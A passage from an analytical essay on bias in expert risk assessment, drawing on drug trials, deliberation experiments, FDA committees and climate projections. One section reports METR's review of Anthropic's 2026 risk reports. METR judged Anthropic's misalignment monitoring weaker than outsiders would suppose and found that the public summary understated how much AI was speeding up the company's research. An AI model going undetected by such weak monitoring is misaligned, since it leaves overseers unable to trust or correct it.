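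*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's own drug, so trials of the same two drugs often reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid. These contradictions are hard to explain as an honest result of companies paying only for trials of drugs they expect to succeed.

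Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on the usual quality checks and were more likely to have adequate blinding, meaning that patients or doctors did not know who was getting which treatment. A company can run a rigorous trial and still bias the result by comparing its drug with a weak competitor or giving the competing drug at the wrong dose. The wording of the conclusions can add further bias, since the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often.

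This suggests that a reader who checks only whether an AI safety test was carefully run may miss most of the bias, which could lie in which test the assessor chose or how they summarised the result. This would apply both to a company that wants to show its model is safe and to a campaign group that wants to show it is unsafe.

### Distortion for a good cause

Drug companies want sales, whereas most people who campaign about AI risk believe they are protecting the public. In *White hat bias*, a paper on obesity research, Cope and Allison (2010) coined the title term for distorting information to serve ends that may seem righteous.

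Their main example concerned two trials that tested whether persuading or helping young people to drink fewer sugary drinks would limit weight gain. Neither trial found a statistically significant effect on average body mass index across all participants, though one found less overweight and obesity in the schools that took part and the other found a benefit among the heaviest teenagers. Cope and Allison read the papers that cited these trials and found that more than two-thirds exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on sugary drinks had worked.

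Careless citation is common and can explain some of these errors without any moral motive. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, estimated that about a quarter of quotations in medical journals contain an error. But Cope and Allison found a much higher rate, and carelessness alone would not produce errors that are nearly all in the same direction.

There are better reasons to doubt that zeal explains the distortion. Cope and Allison judged for themselves which citations were misleading, and both had disclosed financial ties to the food and drinks industry. They also did not measure whether the people who exaggerated cared more about public health than the people who didn't. An author might overstate an earlier result simply to make a new study look more important. So Cope and Allison document a one-sided distortion in a field with a popular cause,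 but only conjecture that zeal produced it.

Those who exaggerated the evidence against sugary drinks may still have been right about the drinks. De Ruyter and colleagues (2012), in *A Trial of Sugar-free or Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Body Weight in Children*, gave 641 children one drink a day for 18 months. The children who got the sugar-free version gained about a kilogram less than those who got the sugary one. That does not excuse anyone who misdescribed the earlier trials, because a government reading their papers in 2009 would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was. An assessment of AI risk could likewise overstate the evidence for a danger that later turns out to be real.

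### Teams with different politics and the same data

Drug trials run by different sponsors use different patients, so critics can always attribute differences in results to differences in patients. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) studied 158 researchers, in 71 teams, who all had the same data. The researchers stated their views on immigration policy, and then every team examined whether immigration affects public support for social programmes.

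The teams ran 1,253 statistical models between them, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration estimated more positive effects on support than teams that opposed it. An earlier version of the paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, gives a plausible mechanism. Teams with strong views in either direction chose methods that other participants, acting as referees, rated lower, and these methods helped produce the more extreme estimates.

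The finding did not hold up well. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but traced the association to a coding error. The way Borjas and Breznau coded a variable effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the dispute, suggests that the study may even have shown no detectable bias, the opposite of what it set out to show. The post adds that immigration research could still be biased, even though this study failed to document it.

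An earlier paper from the same project, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), should have prompted caution. Breznau and a large group of co-authors reported that researchers' prior beliefs barely predicted their results. More than 95% of the variation in results remained unexplained even after the team coded every analytical decision it could identify.

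A finding of no bias from 71 teams would also be inconclusive. If a team's politics correlated with its estimate at 0.26, as allegiance does with results in psychotherapy, a study of this size with one estimate per team would detect the correlation only about 60% of the time. The study is best treated as uninformative about ideology, but it is strong evidence of how far competent people can differ when they analyse the same dataset. Disagreement between two AI experts may reflect the same ordinary variation, so it is not enough reason to suspect their motives.

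### An AI company and its outside reviewer

In 2026, two assessors with different interests, Anthropic and METR, judged the same AI models from overlapping evidence. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blogger's commentary on the report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

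Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

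The disagreement is bigger than the shared word "low" suggests. If a model is safe because its developer trained and monitored it well, a more capable successor might be safe too, but if it is safe only because it can't do much damage, that reassurance no longer holds as capabilities grow.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR had also found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

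METR also thought that the August report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

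Both descriptions are true, but an official who read "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not learn that the company itself thought 2 was plausible. Any bias was in the summary, as with the sponsored drug trials.

METR's own estimate came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Growth in scores on a composite benchmark gave an estimate of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses of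 the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall rate had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level, which is also below two. The company and its critic gave similar estimates, and both were very uncertain.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

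Where the two assessors differed, METR was consistently more worried. One would expect this if Anthropic, which sells the models, played down the risk, but also if METR's staff were inclined to see danger or if a reviewer's job is to look for flaws.

METR is not neutral, but its interests could bias it in different directions. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

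In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. Such ties would tend to make METR lenient.

Other influences would make it harsher. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), the researcher Joe Benton announced a move to METR and wrote that humanity may not survive the transition to AI systems smarter than people. Benton held this view before joining, so the post is evidence about who METR attracts, not about how working there affects a person's judgement. It also doesn't show that Benton had any part in these reviews.

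Comparing one pair of assessors cannot separate these influences. The staff were not randomly assigned to their employers, and no third party with the same access gave a verdict. The assessors' evidence also only partly overlapped. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, while the November team saw much more but did not try the unreleased models. The agreement that risk was low is also weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be, because METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's rating and arguments before they gave their own.

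### From hired experts to AI campaigners

Murrie's experts had no choice about which side they worked for, but AI campaigners choose theirs. Selection and allegiance can therefore both push campaigners' estimates the same way, and comparing campaigners with other experts can't separate the two. Choosing a side might also make the allegiance effect larger, because people may be more loyal to a cause they believe in than Murrie's experts were to a lawyer they had met for 15 minutes. Or it might make the effect smaller, because someone who already put the risk at 30% before joining a campaign has less reason to raise that estimate.

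In the field imagined earlier, the typical expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%, and the odds triple with each standard deviation. If experts on opposite sides moved apart by 0.85 standard deviations, the largest gap Murrie found, one side would typically say about 3% and the other about 8%. Selection alone put the typical campaigner in that field at about 20%. The inputs are invented, but the comparison suggests that selection could easily account for more of the gap between campaigners and their colleagues than allegiance does.

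Many campaigners are unpaid, so they lack one incentive that the forensic experts had. But allegiance could also work without money. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, which studies a possible remedy for allegiance among expert witnesses, lists a sense of belonging to a team and an unconscious tendency to stress evidence that suits it, and volunteers can have both. The obesity literature also suggests that people may misdescribe evidence without being paid to, though it provides little evidence about their motives. The forensic experiment is a closer match for paid lobbyists and company staff on the other side of the AI debate.

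The lack of a scoring manual probably makes estimates of AI risk more vulnerable to this bias. Among Murrie's experts, the gap between sides was larger on the instrument that left more room for judgement, and even that instrument has 20 items with written rules for scoring each. An expert's probability that AI ends in catastrophe is a single number with no scoring rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that researchers have no settled methods even for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Experts are probably at least as swayed by their loyalties when estimating AI risk as when counting an offender's previous convictions.

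Researchers could test for this bias without waiting for a catastrophe by giving a few dozen AI evaluators the same file of safety test results. They could tell some that a company had commissioned the review, others that a campaign group had, and the rest that a neutral regulator had. This last group would provide a neutral comparison, which the forensic experiment lacked.

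## Experiments on groups that must reach agreement

A panel whose members all start with honest, well-founded estimates can still publish a poor one, because they hear one another's views before they sign. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether hearing others makes a group more accurate, but much of the conflict comes from differences in who could influence whom.

### Seeing other people's answers

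*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, who were put in groups of twelve and sat in separate cubicles. The students estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, and answered each question five times. On two questions they saw no one else's answers. On two others they saw the group's average after every round, and on the remaining two they saw everyone's individual answers. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing.

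When students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's central estimate barely improved. The truth also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range, so the range became a worse guide to the truth. The students still grew more confident than when they worked alone.

For example, suppose the true figure is 100 and two people guess 90 and 50, for an average of 70. If each then moves halfway to the average, to 80 and 60, their disagreement halves but the average is still 70.

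The individual guesses have improved on average, though. Their average squared error falls from 1,300 to 1,000, because the person who was far off gained more accuracy than the other lost. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports this kind of gain in groups of six, whose median individual error on a 100-point scale fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after members saw the others' answers once, and to 9.8 after they saw them again. So panel members may be right that discussion improved their own estimates, even if the panel's joint estimate is no better than the average they started with.

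Lorenz and colleagues also noticed that first answers seemed to vary less when students knew others would see them. They suggest the students may have felt uneasy about answering too differently from the group. If so, an expert's first estimate is not fully independent once the expert knows colleagues will read it.

### Who influences whom

The average in the example stayed at 70 because both people moved by the same amount. If the person who said 90 had refused to move, the average would have risen to 75, and if the person who said 50 had refused, it would have fallen to 65. Exchanging numbers therefore improves a group's average if its more accurate members are also more stubborn.

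In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked more than 1,300 people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. They randomly assigned people to work alone, in a decentralised network or in a centralised one. People in the decentralised networks saw the answers of a few others, and everyone had the same number of connections. In the centralised networks, one person had far more influence than anyone else. Decentralised groups became more accurate, because people whose first answers were good tended to revise them less. Centralised groups improved only if the central person happened to pull the average towards the truth.

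This conflicts with Lorenz's experiment less than it seems to. Lorenz's students had roughly equal influence, and their collective error fell slightly, mainly when they saw the group average. Part of that fall was an accident of how the experiment was set up. The students saw the arithmetic mean, which a few huge guesses had inflated, but Lorenz and colleagues judged accuracy by the geometric mean, which was slightly too low. Seeing the higher figure therefore moved the group's estimates up, towards the truth. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) also disputes the claim that seeing others' estimates brings no gain in accuracy.

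A dominant member can even improve a group's estimate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, which reanalyses four datasets covering 2,885 people, finds that the effect of centralisation, where some members have more influence than others, depends on how the first estimates are spread. In Lorenz's murder question, the true figure was 198, the median first guess was 170 and the arithmetic mean was 838. A leader picked at random would probably have guessed well below 838 and pulled the mean towards the truth, whereas equal influence could have left the mean unchanged.

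Experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe are skewed in the same way. A randomly chosen chair would usually pull a panel's mean down, making it more accurate if the mean is too high and less accurate if the worried minority is right. But nobody chooses chairs at random, and any pull from a campaigner such as Bengio would more likely be upwards.

Stubbornness is also a less reliable sign of knowledge among experts than among people guessing calories. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes giving more weight to people who resist influence. On an AI panel, that could give more weight to a campaigner who has signed open letters, or a company scientist whose employer has taken a position, because they refuse to back down in front of colleagues.

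### Groups that start on the same side

Discussion sometimes makes nearly everyone in a group more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. Averaging the members' opinions cannot take the group beyond the range of those opinions.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 Colorado citizens in small groups. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and whether the United States should sign a treaty to combat global warming. On all three issues, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Boulder participants favoured the climate treaty at the start and favoured it more strongly afterwards, while many in Colorado Springs moved from near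 neutral to opposed.

In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike after discussion, so members were not simply going along with the group in public.

If panels on AI risk behaved like this, a panel of the hypothetical campaigners described earlier, whose average estimate was 16%, would finish above 16% rather than drifting back towards the field's 5.1%. A panel of sceptics only would finish below its starting point. One would expect the opposite from people looking for a compromise. The choice of members would then matter even more than the selection arithmetic implies.

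This prediction should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the Colorado groups were discussing what the government should do, not estimating a quantity, and someone can turn against a treaty without changing their forecast of the temperature. Second, polarisation can be justified. If six people start from even odds and each finds independent evidence that on its own makes a danger 60% likely, they should put the probability at about 92% after pooling their evidence. If all six have read the same article, they should stay at 60%. Like-minded AI researchers have probably read many of the same papers, so a large shift after discussion would look suspicious, but a small one might not.

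The effect of deliberation on a jury's judgment depends on the scale the jury uses. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members in total, that had to agree on how to punish a defendant. When juries rated severity on a scale, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. When they set an award in dollars, the verdict was systematically higher than the median juror's figure before deliberation. Schkade and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which it is easier to argue persuasively for a higher award than for a lower one.

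On an AI panel, one side's arguments might also be harder to answer, but it isn't obvious which side's. Both "we can't rule it out" and "it has never happened" are hard to rebut. Groups with mixed views don't necessarily settle on a middle position either. When forecasters who disagreed about AI risk debated it for weeks, neither camp moved far.

### Grant panels that read the same applications

Scientists who review grant applications resemble a panel assessing AI risk more closely than students or jurors do, because they are specialists judging work in their own field without an answer key. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up four panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which all discussed and scored the same pool of real applications.

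After discussing grant applications, reviewers within each of four panels agreed more about which were best, but the panels agreed less with one another. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.08 among individual reviewers, 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels.

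Pier and colleagues attribute some of this divergence to "score calibration talk", in which reviewers comment on the scores themselves. In the remark that gave the paper its title, for example, someone points out that a reviewer's criticisms are harsher than their score. Such talk can usefully give a panel a shared idea of what a score of 3 means, but each panel develops its own. Four panels are too few to show how much of the divergence this talk explains.

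The order in which panel members give their scores matters too. At NIH meetings, the assigned reviewers, usually three, announce their scores before the rest of the panel. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019), in *Laughter and the Chair*, note that the other members anchor their scores to these. Deferring to the assigned reviewers is often sensible because they have read the application most closely, but the average of a dozen people's scores may then mostly reflect the opinions of three.

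Because panels can diverge, readers of a single panel's report can't judge its reliability from how united the members are, although this divergence isn't bias in one direction. Governments have one International AI Safety Report and one UN panel, and because Bengio has a leading role in both, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between panels with no leaders in common. A panel could get a rough estimate of the divergence by having two separate groups of its members draft the same chapter.

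### Voting in turn and voting at once

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drug applications. Until August 2007, members voted aloud in turn and gave their reasons as they went. They now vote at the same time, usually with electronic buttons, and explain their votes afterwards. In 1999, a committee chair asked a Dr Katona to go first on Vioxx, a painkiller that its manufacturer withdrew in 2004 over heart risks. Katona said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

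Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from both periods. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. The drop could have had causes other than the change in voting procedure, such as harder questions in later years, so they built a statistical model of how members vote. In the model, each member has a private assessment of the drug, and some also take account of the votes cast before theirs. They used the simultaneous votes to help estimate how members decide when they cannot see one another's votes, and the order of the sequential votes to estimate how many members were open to influence.

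About half the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of sequential votes changed as a result, because members usually either agreed with the votes already cast or held their own view strongly enough to stick with it. But these changes made the committees look much more united. In a simulation where the two answers started out equally likely, they raised the rate of unanimity from 9% to 25%. As in the economists' models of herding, the changed votes go to whichever side is ahead early on.

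*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. It compares transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings from before and after the change, and finds that under simultaneous voting, discussions covered more varied topics, and members asked one another more questions and shared speaking time more equally. It suggests this is because people who expect to see others' votes have less need to ask for their opinions beforehand. Wider discussion statistically accounted for a little over half of the fall in unanimity, and the voting rule's remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

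That doesn't rule out herding. Messy evidence about a drug would both widen the discussion and split the vote, which may account for part of the link between the two. Both explanations could also be true, since members who plan to follow their colleagues may ask fewer questions.

Later safety problems with the drugs offer a rare check on accuracy. Six of the 70 drugs that committees endorsed and the FDA approved under the old rule later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with five of 145 under the new rule. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious warning, 14 of the 43 reviewed under the old rule later received one, compared with six of the 68 reviewed under the new rule. Committees were no less likely to recommend approval under the new rule, so they had not simply become stricter.

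These results are encouraging but far from conclusive. Every committee switched at once, so there was no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. There were also too few withdrawals to support a firm conclusion. The share of these drugs that carried a boxed warning from the start rose from 39% to 53%, which would leave fewer serious risks to be discovered later. Better committee advice could have caused that rise, but so could a more cautious FDA.

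Whoever speaks first still has influence when members vote simultaneously. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examines meetings with split votes held by the FDA's panel on heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak late were more likely to be in the minority, even when voting was simultaneous. It is more likely that early speakers won over enough colleagues to outnumber late dissenters than that late speakers merely copied the majority, because copying would have put them in the minority less often.

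### Anonymous estimates and Delphi rounds

Collecting members' judgements separately before discussion should help more than doing so at the final vote. In the long-established Delphi method, experts submit estimates anonymously, a coordinator circulates a summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* cites an experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which participants' answers were more accurate when they received either statistics or arguments as feedback than when they received no feedback.

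Lorenz's experiment resembled a Delphi exercise without arguments, and its groups gained little accuracy. A Delphi panel that circulates only numbers may therefore narrow its range of answers and make its members more confident without much changing its central estimate. Circulating reasons at least gives members something to learn from. In either case, the spread of answers in the last round is a poor measure of uncertainty, so a panel that publishes it should also publish the first-round spread.

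Anonymity protects a junior member from a famous colleague's disapproval, but it cannot remove the influence of an earlier discussion. The Colorado participants' anonymous opinions had shifted along with their public ones. A panel that wants independent estimates has to collect them before members talk, and preferably before members know that colleagues will see their estimates.

Discussion can improve experts' decisions, so these findings are not a reason to stop experts from talking. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024), which models how FDA committees learn from discussion, finds that deliberation makes their decisions significantly more accurate. It also finds that changing the deliberation rules or the membership does not uniformly improve outcomes, so a reform that helps one committee may not help another.

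### Panels that draft text for months

These experiments lasted between a few minutes and a day, and most ended in a number or a vote. AI panels have dozens of members and spend months on a text. The extra time should help, because members can read the studies behind a colleague's claim, whereas Lorenz's students saw each other's estimates but couldn't ask for the reasons behind them.

However, the difficulty of the subject suggests that social influence may do more damage to assessments of AI risk. Lorenz and colleagues found that it did less damage on easier questions, and in Newham and Midjord's model, voting in turn does worst when members' information is imprecise. Few questions are harder, or have less precise evidence, than how likely people are to lose control of an AI system that nobody has built yet.

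Members of a new panel may also be unusually deferential. Newham and Midjord estimate that 55% of temporary FDA committee members were open to influence from earlier votes, compared with 38% of regular members. Similarly, *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) found that experienced and talkative members were more likely to vote against the majority. Everyone on the UN's panel was new to it when they wrote its preliminary report. However, newcomers to an FDA committee can defer to colleagues who already know the procedure, and the UN panel had no such colleagues.

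Members of large panels also feel less responsible for the outcome, at least if they decide by majority. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* argues that when a single vote is unlikely to change the outcome, members vote for whatever benefits them most personally. Members of a drug committee, for example, may reject a good drug to avoid any share of the blame for a bad one. Members of an AI panel might fear blame for missing a catastrophe or for raising a false alarm, so the theory doesn't show which way the panel would be biased. It would apply much less under a unanimity rule, because every member could block the text.

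A determined minority can win over a group of this size on some questions. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an experiment in which a committed fifth of the members overturned an established convention in groups of 20 to 30 people. The same share of the UN's forty-member panel would be eight people. But the convention was a name for a picture. No name was right or wrong, and the participants had no evidence to weigh against the minority's persistence. The result is therefore more relevant to a panel's choice of terms than to its estimate of a risk.

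The experimental evidence is weakest on the effect of the rule for reaching agreement. The mock juries needed a joint verdict and the FDA committees did not, but they also differed in almost everything else, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of requiring unanimity. The prediction that unanimous panels will give wide ranges still rests mainly on arithmetic. These experiments also gave people a set question, whereas someone on an AI panel has to write the first draft. That person has much the same role as the NIH's assigned reviewers and decides which risks the other members will argue about.

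## Climate projections checked against later observations

Climate scientists have published forecasts about a contested danger since the 1970s, so outsiders can now compare many of those forecasts with what happened. Like AI risk, the field has researchers who campaign, critics who accuse them of alarmism, and a large international panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), that seeks agreement and that governments rely on.

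Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists are "erring on the side of least drama" by systematically preferring the less alarming of the estimates their evidence allows. This is the opposite of the bias that critics allege.

### The case for least drama

Their strongest example is sea level. The IPCC's 2001 report projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. They also cite Arctic summer ice, which melted faster than models had simulated, and the upper ocean, which took up 50% more heat between 1963 and 2003 than earlier calculations implied. Rainfall in already rainy areas intensified faster than predicted. No IPCC projection had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds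 more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

Brysse and colleagues don't find understatement in every area. Global temperature rose about as fast as the IPCC's reports after 1990 had projected. On hurricanes, the IPCC's claims were close to those of a separate group of ten experts with a wide range of views, and slightly stronger on one point.

They also concede some over-predictions. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and more sea-level rise than occurred. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would wait for a complete story before issuing another press release. In Morris's model, this kind of penalty for false alarms makes honest experts cautious.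 A comparable Arctic hole opened in 2011.

Brysse and colleagues attribute the pattern to the qualities scientists admire in one another: restraint, dispassion, moderation and scepticism. A dramatic result provokes emotion, which many scientists feel has no place in their work, so they demand more evidence for it than for an undramatic one. Political attacks also encourage caution, but the researchers doubt that attacks are the main cause, because the IPCC draws scientists from all over the world and the worst attacks were in the United States. They also describe geologists who resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too sensational, in a debate where no industry or policy was at stake.

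Some of this evidence is less independent than Brysse and colleagues suggest. They note that *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 review, reached much the same conclusion as a 2007 comparison led by the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, and they describe the review as an independent analysis by a different group. But Rahmstorf was an author of both, and the two drew on much of the same data.

### Sea level

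*Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) updated the 2007 comparison with five more years of data. Satellites measured sea level rising by 3.2 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2011, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0. The IPCC's 2007 report had found a similar gap for 1961 to 2003, with a modelled average of 1.2 millimetres a year and a measured rise of 1.8. That longer record makes a temporary surge of melting a less likely explanation for the gap after 1993.

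Rahmstorf had a stake in this result. In a 2013 post on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, he recounts developing a rival method of projecting sea level in 2006 and offering it to the IPCC, which did not use it. His method gives higher figures. This doesn't make the satellite data wrong, but his stake may have influenced the broad conclusion he drew. In the Potsdam Institute's *Projected sea-level rise may be underestimated*, he says the findings highlight that the IPCC is "far from being alarmist".

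An older IPCC report was much more accurate. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, a 2025 comparison by Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf, the IPCC projected in 1996 that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and it rose by 9. A critic would therefore find a serious understatement or a small one depending on whether they scored only the 2001 report or only the 1996 report.

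However, the 1996 total was close partly by luck. The report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, but its total was only about 1 centimetre too low, so some other part of the projection must have been roughly a centimetre too high. Scientists at the time knew little about how warm ocean water can melt the Antarctic ice sheet from below, and Greenland's ice flowed into the sea faster than they had expected.

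The 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, leaving out the disputed losses from ice flowing faster into the sea. Recent measurements make the lower part of that range look very unlikely. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) gives an average rise of 3.4 millimetres a year for 1993 to 2024, or about 10.5 centimetres in total, and 4.7 millimetres a year for 2014 to 2023. If the sea kept rising at 4.7 millimetres a year for another 70 years, the total since 1993 would reach about 43 centimetres. For the total to be only 18 centimetres, the rise would have to slow to roughly a quarter of that rate.

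The newest projections do not show the same tendency. WCRP reports that tide-gauge trends from 1970 to 2023, extended to 2050, support the middle of the range in the IPCC's 2021 report. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found that regional projections agreed with filtered observations over 96% of the ocean's area. The projections tended to be too high for the part of the rise that comes from changes in mass, mainly melting ice. The older reports were weakest on ice sheets, so this hints that modellers have corrected the error, perhaps slightly too much.

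The IPCC has also changed how it presents the worst cases. One of its charts now includes a dashed line for unlikely but very damaging ice-sheet processes that scientists cannot rule out. In 2007, that possibility appeared only in the caveats to the projected range.

### Arctic sea ice

A 2007 study led by Julienne Stroeve found that Arctic sea ice in September, when its extent is lowest each year, had shrunk faster than in nearly all simulations by the climate models of the day. Stroeve, Kattsov and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Trends in Arctic sea ice extent from CMIP5, CMIP3 and observations* (2012). Between 1979 and 2011, the September ice shrank by 0.84 million square kilometres per decade. The older models simulated an average loss of 0.35 million per decade and the newer ones 0.50 million, about 60% of the observed decline.

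Stroeve and colleagues cautioned that the real decline might have been a rare natural swing on top of a slower trend caused by people. Arctic ice varies a great deal naturally, and in 16% of the newer simulations the trend over those 33 years was indistinguishable from zero. They also noted that modellers may have tuned the newer models more closely to sea ice. If so, part of the improvement came from fitting models to a decline that had already happened, which is much easier than predicting one.

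Arctic sea ice loss then slowed. England, Polvani and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, found no statistically significant decline in September ice between 2005 and 2024. The loss was four to five times slower than in the fastest 20-year period on record, 1993 to 2012. In climate model simulations, the chance of a pause like this was nearly 20%, though it ranged from 0% to about 40% across individual models. England and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that natural variation contributed at least as much as human influence to the steep losses of the 2000s. If that is right, the models had seemed to underestimate ice loss partly because natural variation was temporarily adding to it.

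The pause also showed that some forecasts were too alarming. After sea ice reached record lows in 2007 and 2012, a few researchers predicted that the Arctic would have its first ice-free summer before 2020, which did not happen. These predictions came from individuals and small teams, while most models projected a date decades later.

The pause in Arctic sea-ice loss may be ending, at least in winter. Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026), in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, found that two winters of record-low ice had made the 20-year winter decline statistically significant again. Over 30 years, the winter decline had never been interrupted. These findings concern winter ice, whereas the charge that models projected ice loss too slowly is based on the September record.

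The date of the comparison therefore has a large effect on the conclusion. Brysse and colleagues revised their paper in August 2012, as Arctic sea ice approached its record low. Few other dates would have made the models appear to underestimate ice loss by more.

### Global temperature

Projections of global temperature are the best test because there are many of them and the measurements are good. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with later observations. Ten agreed with the observed warming, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

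A projection can go wrong because the modeller misunderstood the climate, or because people emitted more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues compared warming with "forcing", the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. They calculated

implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing),

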